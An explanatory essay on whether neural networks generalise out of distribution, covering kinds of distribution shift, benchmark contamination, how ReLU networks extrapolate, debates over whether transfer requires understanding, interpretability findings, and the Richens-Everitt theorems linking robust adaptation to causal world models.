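# Do neural networks generalise out of distribution? The evidence for and against

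## What it means to generalise outside the training distribution

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures the error in each output and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The network generalises if it does well on examples it was not trained on. It generalises out of distribution (OOD) if it does well on examples of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data.

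Researchers disagree about how far neural networks can generalise outside their training distribution. On the structure account, networks succeed on new cases because they have learned rules that hold beyond their training data. On the coverage account, they succeed only to the extent that the training data contained similar cases. Part of the disagreement is over what "out of distribution" (OOD) means. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four meanings and warn that people may think they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases.

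### The assumption behind an ordinary test

Someone who wants a program to tell cats from dogs collects labelled photographs, trains a network on most of them and keeps the rest as a test set. The test score is a fair estimate of how the network will do on future photographs if they come from the same source as the originals. That source is called the training distribution, and it includes both the range of possible cases and how often each occurs. Statisticians write it as P(x, y), the probability of input x occurring with label y.

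*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likens the same-source assumption to a contract that is often broken in real use. If P is the training distribution and Q is the distribution in use, the error on Q equals the error on P plus the difference between the two errors. Collecting more data from P improves the estimate of the first term but not of the second.

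*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company asked university students to donate instead. A classifier could have separated the students from the patients almost perfectly, because the two groups differed in age, hormone levels, exercise and drinking habits. A test set held out from the same samples would have confirmed the high accuracy, but that accuracy would not have carried over to real patients.

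A distribution shift is a difference between the training cases and the test cases. The three main kinds in the textbook differ in what changes and what stays the same.

- In covariate shift the inputs change, but the right label for any given input does not. A network trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat.
- In label shift the frequencies of the labels change, while the inputs that go with each label look as they did before. Flu patients have much the same symptoms in July as in January, but there are far more of them in January.
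- In concept shift the relation between input and label changes. The same fizzy drink goes by different names in different parts of the United States.

Concept shift is a poor test of a learner's skill. If nothing in the input indicates the region, no learner can work out the local word for the drink. Most of the debate about networks therefore concerns changed inputs, where a right answer exists and a network could in principle have learned the rule for it from the training data.

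### Models with more than one training set

Theph​rase "training data" is clear enough for a classifier trained once on one collection of pictures, but less clear for a large language model, which is trained in stages. The first stage is pretraining, which is broad training on enormous amounts of text. The next is fine-tuning, a narrower round of training (often several) that starts from the pretrained weights. For example, Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its data, has a general pretraining mix followed by separate datasets of worked examples, of preferred and rejected answers, and of problems for trial-and-error learning.

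A model can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a user pastes in three restaurant reviews with star ratings and a fourth without one, the model will supply the missing rating.

A task can be absent from the fine-tuning data and the prompt but common in the pretraining data. An experimenter who fine-tunes a model on one task and sees it improve on another has observed transfer, which is the use of what was learned on one task or kind of data to do better on another. The improvement doesn't show that the second task was new to the model, because the pretraining data may have included it.

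The worst case is contamination, where the training data contains test items or close variants of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs for models to fix. OpenAI tested leading models from three companies, including its own, and each could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. OpenAI no longer reports scores on the test.

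Close variants of a test item are much harder to find in training data than verbatim copies. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for "semantic duplicates", items that are worded differently from a test item but pose the same problem, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. Standard filters mostly match shared strings of text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

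The same team then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not trained on. It did not rise on a related test of detective puzzles, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scores near chance on them anyway. So the text of a test item can be new to a model even when the item is well within the model's training distribution.

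### Why no learner can handle every shift

Suppose everyone starts calling cats "dogs" and dogs "cats", so that the pictures stay the same but every label is wrong. Dive into Deep Learning uses this case to show that, without some assumption about how training and test data are related, it is impossible to learn a classifier that still works after the change. The same difficulty arises when the correct label for each input stays the same and only the distribution of inputs changes.

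Suppose the training data consists of pairs (x, x²), with x between −1 and 1. One rule that fits is y = x² everywhere. Another is y = x² between −1 and 1, and y = 2|x| − 1 outside. Both rules fit every example that could be drawn from that range, so more data from it can't distinguish them, but at x = 3 they give 9 and 5. A learner would get identical data whichever rule was true, so it would have no basis for answering differently in the two cases, and its answer at x = 3 would be wrong in at least one of them.

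The problem is worse with a finite sample. If the training inputs are x₁ to xₙ, we can add c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ) to x². The extra term is zero at every training point, so the new curve passes through all the data, and we can choose c to give it any value at x = 3.

When several rules fit the training data equally well, a learner's inductive bias determines which one it prefers. This bias comes from the network's architecture, the training algorithm and the form in which the data is presented. More generally, the no-free-lunch theorems show that no single algorithm can do well on all problems without strong assumptions. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) adds that even among shifts a model could reasonably handle, it is hard for one model to handle them all at once.

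These theorems cover all conceivable problems, most of which are patternless noise, so they don't show that neural networks generalise badly on the problems people care about. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that those problems share a good deal of structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit it well. If so, the theorems matter little in practice. Whether a network generalises would then depend on the facts of each case, namely which rule the network's biases favour and whether that rule still holds where the test cases lie.

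### A worked example: squares

The preferred rule for simple networks is known. They usually continue in a straight line beyond the training data. Most of them use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Its graph is flat up to a single bend and then slopes, so the graph of the whole network is made of straight pieces. Within the training range, training places the bends so that the pieces follow the data. Outside it, there are no data to fit with another bend, so the last piece tends to continue.

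Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a version of this for an idealised network with two layers, infinite width and infinitely small training steps. Its predictions approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin. They also tested ordinary networks on more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and settings, training on ranges such as −1 to 1 and testing out to 2, 5 or 10. In over 96% of sampled directions, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the network's output just past the edge of the training data.

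Apply that to y = x² on the range −1 to 1. At the edge the curve has height 1 and slope 2, so a straight continuation is y = 2x − 1. (A real network's last piece will have a slightly different slope, so these figures are approximate.)

| x | True value, x² | Straight continuation, 2x − 1 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.2 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 100 | 19 | 81% |

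Xu and colleagues then changed the bias by replacing the ReLU with a unit that squares its input. A two-layer network with this unit extrapolated quadratic functions well, but a four-layer one did not. Three rounds of squaring allow powers of x up to the eighth, and many such curves look like a parabola between −1 and 1 but not at 3. So to extrapolate well, a network must be able to represent the right rule and must also learn it in training.

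ReLU networks extrapolate when the true rule is a straight line, provided the training data varies in every direction. If one feature never changes in training, or takes only positive values, the network can extrapolate incorrectly along that feature. Xu and colleagues give the example of a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Some combinations of animal and background are missing, so the data doesn't determine how the network should handle them.

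Larger networks do not always extrapolate in straight lines either. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move further from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, roughly the best guess one could make without looking at the input. This is safer than continuing along a line, but it is still a tendency of the network, and whether it gives a good answer depends on the problem.

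### Where "outside" begins

If a model has one input variable and was trained on values from −1 to 1, then 3 is clearly outside the training range. A small photograph has thousands of variables. For inputs like this, the natural extension of "range" is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

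Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that nearly everything counts as outside under this definition. They start from a theorem about points scattered evenly in a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion for d = 100. Real images behave similarly. When the researchers described each image by 10 of the 512 numbers in a trained network's internal representation, 90% of test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

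These were ordinary test images from the same source as the training images, and networks classify such images well. By the hull definition, networks extrapolate all the time, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the definition can't be used to predict how well a model will do.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric argument but disputes the choice of coordinates. If training points lie along an arc, a new point on the arc between two of them is outside their convex hull, because it lies off the straight chord that joins them, but it is between them when measured along the arc. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the last hidden layer of small image classifiers to eight numbers, sometimes four, and found that this preserved their accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images fell inside the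 hull, though closeness to individual training points tracked accuracy better than hull membership did. The experiments cover only small networks on handwritten digits and tiny photographs, but they show that the same image can be outside the training data in one representation and inside it in another.

A cruder obstacle for language models is that outsiders mostly don't know what the models were trained on. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose and found that training data "continues to be opaque". Publishing the data only partly solves this. Spiesberger and colleagues had access to Olmo 3's data, but they searched only a 1% sample of the pretraining portion.

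One way round this is to build a model whose training data is fully known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small language model trained from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which should contain essentially no spelling mistakes. The experimenters then added typos to a chosen share of the words. Typos are out of distribution for this model, whereas a model trained on the web would have seen many of them.

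The claim that neural networks generalise out of distribution therefore cannot be tested until we specify a training set, a shift and a standard of success. In the example of squares, a ReLU network trained between −1 and 1 passes at x = 1.1 if an error of 1% is acceptable, but fails badly at x = 3, where a two-layer squaring network can pass. The standard matters as much as the distance from the training data. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of cat and dog photographs right and 70% of cartoons. Its score on cartoons is 25 points lower than on photographs but 20 points higher than the 50% expected from guessing, so some of what it learned clearly carried over.

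## The argument that transfer requires understanding

Some researchers doubt that neural networks could do well far outside their training data, whichever training set and shift an experimenter picks. Their reason concerns what success on new cases requires. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. To succeed on really new cases, a system must understand its subject. It has to grasp why things hold, as well as what usually goes with what.
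2. Neural networks learn only statistical associations, which is not understanding.
3. Therefore, networks cannot succeed on really new cases.
4. Therefore, when a network seems to succeed on one, its training data must have contained similar cases.

Step 4, the coverage account, follows from step 3 if "really new" means unlike anything in the training data, so the dispute is over the two premises.

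### From failure to a lack of understanding

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes closest to making the whole argument in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He argues that robust AI requires "deep understanding", which includes being able to look at any scenario and say who did what, where, when, how and why. In his view, systems without internal models of the world get some things right by drawing on vast stores of correlations, but they are unreliable when circumstances differ from the training data. He doesn't think this limit applies to all machines, and he wants to combine networks with symbolic programs, in which a rule such as y = x + 2 applies to every number, including numbers the program has never processed.

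His main example is a small network that learns to copy binary numbers. It is trained only on even numbers, such as 0010 and 1000. The network then copies new even numbers such as 1110 correctly. But given 1111, it typically answers 1110, and given 0011 it answers 0010. Adding more layers or units doesn't help.

The network fails because it trains only on even numbers, which always end in 0 in binary, so its last input is 0 throughout training. The weights from that input are multiplied by 0, so they contribute nothing to the output and the training errors don't change them. The last output unit also learns to produce 0 whatever the input.

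This failure reveals the inductive bias of one network design, not necessarily a lack of understanding. As with the squares, the training data fits two rules equally well: "copy all four digits" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0". People prefer the first because they treat all the digits alike. Marcus's network gives each output unit its own weights, so nothing it learns about one digit carries over to the next. A network that applied the same weights at every position would copy 1111 correctly. Marcus himself notes that such results depend heavily on how the experimenter sets up the problem.

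Marcus also collected mistakes by GPT-2, an early language model. When told that six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, it answered that there were seventeen frogs. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that Marcus and Ernest Davis have continued to document mistakes of this kind as signs that language models lack understanding. But particular mistakes quickly become outdated. By 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A defender of the argument can reply that later models have simply trained on more problems of the same sort. This may be true, but unless someone checks the training data, the same reply could be made to any success.

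Tests that remove a suspected shortcut provide better evidence. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) call brittleness a key indicator that AI systems lack understanding. By brittleness they mean unpredictable errors and poor generalisation. They describe a test in which a model reads an argument and picks which of two statements is consistent with it. One argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The two statements are that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT, another early language model, scored almost as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the data to remove such cues, BERT's accuracy fell to about chance.

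### From success to understanding

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting the next word well requires understanding the reality that produced the text. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, recount his example of a detective story. To predict how the story ends, a model needs some grasp of its particular facts, lies and motives, because always guessing "the butler" will not work.

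Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly suggests that perhaps one could even say that AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, understands protein folding. It has made predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and a high fraction are very accurate.

Specialists were evenly split when Mitchell and Krakauer wrote. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes two contradictory reactions to the same systems, that they must genuinely understand to succeed at some tasks and that they cannot understand at all if they fail at others.

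The two reactions rest on different assumptions. Anyone who infers understanding from transfer relies on premise 1, that transfer requires understanding. But a failure to transfer shows a lack of understanding only if the converse holds, that whatever understands will transfer. The converse is doubtful, because people who understand arithmetic still get sums wrong.

The sceptic has a further problem if the only evidence for premise 2 is that networks fail on new cases. The sceptic is then inferring a lack of understanding from past failures, and using it to predict more failures. The appeal to understanding adds no evidence beyond the past failures, which can't establish that networks will always fail.

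### What "understanding" means

Many philosophers connect understanding with the ability to handle new and hypothetical cases. Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, imagines a woman whose knee knocks a table and spills her coffee. Someone who hears about this from a reliable witness knows that the knock caused the spill, but might still be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, or whether it would have spilled without a knock. Understanding why it spilled seems to bring the ability to answer such questions.

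Alison Hills calls a related ability "cognitive control". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) illustrates it with the claim that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. A person can accept that whole claim on someone's word while barely seeing how its two parts connect, but someone who understands it can use the connection to draw further conclusions. Henk de Regt and others hold that people who grasp how things are connected can apply that grasp to new cases, as a mechanic can make sense of an unfamiliar engine. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa reply that such abilities are not special to understanding, since even knowing that a traffic light is red requires being able to tell when it isn't.

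In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld instead proposes that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. Wilkenfeld describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire logic proof to write it out quickly in an exam, and who would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. An experienced logician remembers a few central ideas and general methods, and rebuilds the proof from them.

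Information theory makes this precise. Write L for the length of a description in bits. A model M compresses data D if

L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D)

where L(M) is the cost of stating the model and L(D | M) is the cost of stating whatever the model leaves unexplained. Take a string of 1,000 binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1. Written out, it takes 1,000 bits. Suppose that stating the rule "alternate, starting with 0" takes 100 bits. If ten digits break the rule, listing their positions takes about 10 bits each, so the total is about 200 bits, a fifth of the original.

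Queloz and Beckmann think compression is a consequence of understanding, but not the same thing. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have compressed Brahe's records by copying them out in shorthand, but only Kepler's version helps anyone predict where Venus will be. Queloz and Beckmann therefore define understanding as having a mental model that captures how the parts of a domain relate to one another and makes prediction and compression possible. A network can predict orbits without having learned the law of gravity, so accurate prediction doesn't by itself reveal which model a system has.

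They also point out that a learner can only compress data it already has, but the aim is to predict data it hasn't seen. In Marcus's example, "copy the first three digits, then write 0" compresses the even numbers at least as well as the correct rule does. A learner can therefore compress its training data very well and still fail when the distribution shifts.

### How a definition can make the argument circular

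Some philosophers go further than Grimm or Hills and identify understanding with competence. Queloz and Beckmann cite Robert Brandom, for whom understanding is practical mastery, and Philipp Koralus, for whom competence is the part of understanding worth caring about. If understanding is the ability to succeed on new cases, premise 1 means that success on new cases requires the ability to succeed on new cases, which is true by definition, whatever experiments show. Premise 2 then means that networks cannot succeed on new cases, which is the conclusion.

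The words "really new" can cause the same problem. If a sceptic decides after every success that the case was not really new, no result could count against step 3. This is another reason to specify the training set and the shift before the test.

A definition can also settle premise 2 in advance. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* treats understanding in general as a matter of degree, but takes deep understanding to be human-like "by definition". On that usage, a network that worked very differently from a human mind would lack deep understanding however well it performed. But then it is unclear why success on new cases should require deep understanding. A pocket calculator correctly multiplies numbers that nobody has ever multiplied before, and there is nothing human-like about how it does so. (It did not learn to multiply from examples,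 so it is no evidence about what learning can achieve.)

Premise 1 becomes a factual claim if we define understanding by what goes on inside a system and measure transfer separately. Queloz and Beckmann do this by treating competence as a matter of behaviour and understanding as a matter of how a mind organises what it knows, so two students can have the same exam results but differ in understanding. Researchers could then compare how systems with and without a suitable internal model do on new cases.

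On this definition, premise 1 could be false. Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that reliable competence can have other sources. Achilles, for example, was formidable in many kinds of battle largely because of his strength, endurance and reflexes. The premise is more plausible for tasks such as astronomical prediction, where success depends on information about how things relate. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt supports a version of the premise in which a causal model takes the place of understanding.

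### What researchers have found inside networks

Researchers can already look for internal models in some networks. Freeborn's *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* discusses experiments on modular addition, the kind we do on a clock, where 10 + 5 = 3. The experimenters trained a network on a random share of all possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon got the training pairs right but did no better than chance on the others. Much later in training, its accuracy on the others rose sharply to near perfect.

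The researchers then found that the network had learned to convert addition into rotation. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 corresponds to a turn of 300 degrees and 5 to a turn of 150 degrees. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The same procedure works for every pair of numbers, and the evidence that the network uses it comes from its internal calculations as well as its score.

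However, the test pairs came from the same pool of numbers as the training pairs, so this was not an out-of-distribution test. The network receives each number as a separate symbol with no visible digits, so it would have no basis for handling a symbol that never appeared in training.

Language models are much harder to inspect, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a finding from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers identified a pattern of internal activity, known as a feature, that responds to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages. Its strongest responses occur only when the bridge is present. To test whether the feature also affects the model's answers, the researchers forced it to ten times its usual maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered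 that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature's effect on the answer is evidence that the model has something like a concept of the bridge, though it doesn't show that the model can reason about bridges in unfamiliar situations.

Beckmann and Queloz use such findings to argue against asking whether language models understand, yes or no. They distinguish three levels of understanding:

- conceptual understanding, where one feature links the many ways in which a thing can appear;
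- understanding of the state of the world, where the model connects features into facts and keeps track of changes;
- principled understanding, where a compact mechanism replaces a collection of memorised facts, as in modular addition.

These mechanisms exist alongside memorised passages and rough rules of thumb. Beckmann and Queloz think the useful question is which mechanism a given model uses for a given task.

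Freeborn similarly hypothesises that networks often do understand, but in disconnected pieces that each work only locally, which he calls "fractured understanding". He gives three reasons to expect this. Large networks can fit the same data in many ways, many of which are patchworks of such pieces. Training works by small adjustments, which tend to produce a patchwork before a single general rule. And once a patchwork gets the training examples right, nothing in the basic training process pushes the network to replace it. In the modular addition experiments, a penalty on large weights, which favours simpler solutions, provided that push. Freeborn reports that without the penalty, the network goes on memorising indefinitely.

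If either view is right, some networks have learned more than surface associations for at least some tasks, so premise 2 is not true of all networks. The coverage account could still be correct for most of what networks do.

In *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) also reject the choice between "genuine understanding" and "pattern matching", and propose that language models build their own form of understanding from their training text. Mitchell and Krakauer similarly suggest that statistical correlations on a very large scale might count as a new, non-human form of understanding, and ask whether it would still make sense to call such correlations "spurious". For the debate about generalisation, whether the correlations continue to hold after a shift matters more than whether they are called understanding.

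### The same dispute about people

Psychologists disagreed about transfer in people long before neural networks existed. Many educators believed that subjects such as Latin trained the mind in general. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901), Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this by having people practise tasks such as estimating the areas of rectangles. Much of the improvement disappeared when the participants moved on to other shapes and sizes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share "identical elements", which is close to a coverage account of human learning.

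Charles Judd (1908), in *The Relation of Special Training to General Intelligence*, argued that understanding a principle helps people transfer a skill. He had boys throw darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target is not quite where it appears to be. Judd taught one group about refraction and left the other to learn from practice alone. With the target 12 inches down, the groups did about equally well. When Judd raised it to 4 inches, the boys who knew the principle adjusted quickly, whereas the others kept making the corrections that had worked at 12 inches.

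Judd avoided the circularity of inferring understanding from success, because he decided which boys to teach. But he published no detailed scores. Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder repeated the experiment with air rifles in *Transfer of Training in Learning to Hit a Submerged Target* (1941) and reported figures. Boys who had learned the theory needed fewer shots to master the second depth, but the advantage was modest. The untaught boys also mastered the second depth faster than the first, so some transfer occurred without the explanation.

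A follower of Thorndike could reply that refraction is an element common to both depths. But if a shared principle counts as an identical element, Thorndike's theory fits Judd's result only because it no longer conflicts with Judd's view.

### What the structure and coverage accounts predict

The coverage account has a comparable weakness. It attributes success to "similar" training cases, but if any two problems that obey the same rule count as similar, it no longer differs from the structure account. Similarity therefore has to mean something else, such as sharing wording, numbers or intermediate steps. The two accounts then make different predictions, which we can test without deciding what understanding is.

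| Change to the test cases | Structure account | Coverage account |
|---|---|---|
| They become less like the training data, but the same rule holds and they are no harder | Accuracy stays roughly level | Accuracy falls |
| They look familiar, but one changed detail changes the right answer | Accuracy stays high | The network tends to give the familiar answer |
| They stay the same, but the experimenter removes similar cases from training and leaves enough others to learn the rule | Accuracy barely changes | Accuracy falls |

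The condition that the cases are no harder matters because small errors accumulate over longer problems. Suppose a network has learned the correct method for long addition and gets each step right 99% of the time. It will get about 90% of ten-step sums right, but only about 37% of hundred-step sums (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). If its training data contained only short sums, this decline could look like evidence for the coverage account, even though the network used the correct method throughout.

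A network can also fail by consistently following the wrong rule. The ReLU network that continues x² as a straight line makes entirely regular errors. Queloz and Beckmann list patterned errors among the signs of understanding, on the grounds that they reflect the limits of the system's model. The straight line shows that this sign is fallible, because patterned errors are evidence that the network is following a rule but not that the rule is a good one.

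If Freeborn is right that networks learn in pieces, their results may fit neither column of the table. Accuracy should then stay high across some distance from the training data, as the structure account predicts, and drop suddenly where one of the pieces ends. An experiment that tested only one distance could support either account, depending on whether that distance came before or after the drop.

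## A theorem that ties adaptation to causal models

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of premise 1, that transfer requires understanding, with "understanding" replaced by "a causal model". They showed that if an agent, meaning any system that makes decisions, does nearly as well as possible under a large enough set of distribution shifts, it must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The result holds however the agent is built or trained, so it covers neural networks.

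### Causal models, interventions and regret

A causal model has two parts. One is a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. The other is the probability of each variable's values, given the variables that point to it.

The graph matters because the same data can often fit several graphs that make different predictions when conditions change. Suppose that on one hospital ward most patients have flu, and that flu and fever nearly always occur together. Multiplying P(flu) by P(fever | flu) gives the same joint probabilities as multiplying P(fever) by P(flu | fever), so the ward's records fit "flu causes fever" and "fever causes flu" equally well. A doctor then moves to a similar ward where every patient has taken a drug that prevents fever. If flu causes fever, the absence of fever is no longer evidence against flu, and the best guess for each patient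 is still flu. If fever caused flu, these patients would be as unlikely to have flu as the patients without fever on the old ward.

Giving the drug is an intervention, an outside change to how a variable gets its value. The notation do(X = x) means forcing X to take the value x. Richens and Everitt use local interventions, which replace each value v of a variable with f(v), whatever values the other variables have. A local intervention can set the variable to a fixed value, add a constant to it, or swap yes and no. A mixture of interventions applies one of several, chosen at random with set probabilities. For example, the drug might be given to a random 30% of patients.

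A policy is a rule that turns what the agent observes into a decision. Regret, written δ, is the expected payoff of the best policy minus that of the agent's policy. If a right guess earns 1 and a wrong guess 0, and the best policy is right 80% of the time, an agent that is right 77% of the time has a regret of 0.03.

### The three theorems

In the theorems, the agent receives a description of the shift σ and responds with a policy π_σ, without retraining. Someone who knows the variables and the payoffs, but not the causal model, then examines the policies.

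- **Theorem 1.** If π_σ is optimal for every mixture of local interventions σ, the policies determine the graph G and the probabilities P exactly, for all variables that affect the payoff.
- **Theorem 2.** If the regret is at most δ for every such σ, the policies determine an approximate model P′ with |P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ). Here vᵢ is a value of variable i and paᵢ the values of the variables that point to it. The error bound γ(δ) is zero when δ = 0 and grows linearly while δ is small. The recovered graph may lack arrows for weak influences.
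- **Theorem 3.** Conversely, anyone with a causal model whose probabilities are wrong by at most a small ε can work out policies whose regret grows linearly with ε.

The first two theorems assume that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff, and that no single policy is best in every environment. They also hold only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require finely balanced probabilities, for example when a variable changes the spread of the payoff but never its average.

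Theorem 1 goes beyond the obvious point that an agent that chooses well under every intervention has information about the effects of interventions. The proof has to recover the probabilities of hidden variables from the agent's choices alone, even though a policy specifies only which decision is best, without any probabilities, and need not include most of the variables.

### Recovering the model from an agent's guesses

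The proof does this by finding the point at which the agent's decision switches. Take an agent that guesses a binary variable Y and earns 1 if it is right. With probability p, an experimenter forces Y to 1, and otherwise leaves it alone. The best guess flips from 0 to 1 when

p + (1 − p) P(Y = 1) = 1/2

If the agent flips at p = 0.25, then P(Y = 1) = 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. We can calculate this probability from the point where the agent flips, even though it only ever answers 0 or 1.

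Suppose the experimenter was holding a second variable, X, at 0 throughout. Then the probability that Y = 1 under do(X = 0) is 1/3. Next, the experimenter holds X at 1. The agent now guesses 1 from the start, so the experimenter forces Y to 0 with probability p instead, and the agent flips when (1 − p) P(Y = 1) = 1/2. If it flips at p = 0.375, the probability that Y = 1 under do(X = 1) is 0.8. Changing X from 0 to 1 changes the probability that Y = 1, so X influences Y. If Y caused X, the two probabilities would be equal.

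In larger graphs, we have to work backwards from the payoff. Suppose a third variable, W, influences Y only through X. (The experimenter can check this by holding X fixed and changing W.) With W held at 0 and X left alone, the agent's guess switches from 0 to 1 at p = 1/6, which gives P(Y = 1) = 0.4. We already know that this probability is 1/3 when X = 0 and 0.8 when X = 1, so an average of 0.4 means that X = 1 with probability 1/7. The agent's guesses about Y therefore reveal how W affects X, even though the agent never guessed X itself.

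An agent with some regret may flip too early or too late. If its regret in this game is at most δ, it flips when the probability of Y = 1 is within δ/2 of one half. A flip at p = 0.25 then implies that P(Y = 1) is 1/3, give or take 2δ/3. With a regret of 0.03, the error is at most 0.02. An error of this size would hide an influence that moved the probability from 0.33 to 0.35, but the jump from 1/3 to 0.8 would show up even with a regret of 0.3.

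Richens and Everitt also simulated 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden binary variables, one of which influenced the other. They allowed the agent a regret of up to 30% of the difference in expected payoff between its two decisions. The procedure still found the right direction of influence about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How far the theorem supports the argument

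Richens and Everitt conclude that "there is no robust control without 'understanding'", where understanding means having learned a causal model. This definition avoids the circularity of equating understanding with success on new cases. But the sceptic's argument also needs premise 2, that networks lack understanding, and the theorem does not support that premise. If a network did well under all the required shifts, the theorem would imply that it had learned a causal model.

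The theorem does imply a limit on what a learner can get from training data, much like the one in the example of squares. Without further data or assumptions, no learner trained on one ward's records can be prepared for every intervention.

The theorem also doesn't favour the structure account over the coverage account. A huge table that lists the best guess for every shift, with p in steps of 0.001, would have tiny regret. The procedure would therefore recover a good causal model from it, even though the table only looks up stored answers. Evidence for the structure account would have to come from an agent that trained on a few shifts and then did well on the rest.

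*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a LessWrong forum post, objects to the term "world model" on similar grounds. A claim that an agent has a world model is normally about its internal workings, whereas the theorem concerns only behaviour. The recovered model also uses whatever variables the experimenter chose. If one experimenter asked a person about salt and blood pressure, and another asked the same person about diet and life expectancy, they would recover different causal models, and neither would have to match how the person thinks.

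The same author finds it unnatural that the agent receives a description of each shift, since real agents have to detect changes through their senses. One of the paper's authors agreed in a reply, but pointed out that coping with an unannounced shift is strictly harder. An agent that can do so could ignore the description if given one, so the theorem applies to it too. This answers the objection to the proof, but fewer agents meet the theorem's conditions when shifts are unannounced. In the guessing game, for example, an agent that observes nothing and doesn't know p can't tell when to switch.

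The size of the required set of shifts limits the theorem's use even more. The set includes mixtures of local interventions on every variable that matters, including hidden ones, and such mixtures can produce any distribution over those variables. Ordinary experiments test only a few shifts. Suppose the agent correctly answers 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1. We learn only that P(Y = 1) is below one half. If it also correctly answers 0 at p = 0.2 and 1 at p = 0.3, we can narrow the probability to between 0.29 and 0.38, but we still know nothing about whether X influences Y. Richens and Everitt expect that success on a smaller set of shifts would still imply some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

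Later work has removed the assumption that decisions don't affect the environment. The assumption suits a classifier, whose labels don't change the pictures, but not a robot that moves things around. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that agents whose decisions affect the environment must also have learned a causal model if they adapt to the shifts. Their shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), works through a case in which the agent's decision affects X, and X may affect Y. The points at which the agent switches decisions give a probability of 0.7 that Y = 0 when X is 0, and 0.1 when X is 1, so X does affect Y. The method in that paper requires an agent that always decides optimally.

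### New goals in a familiar environment

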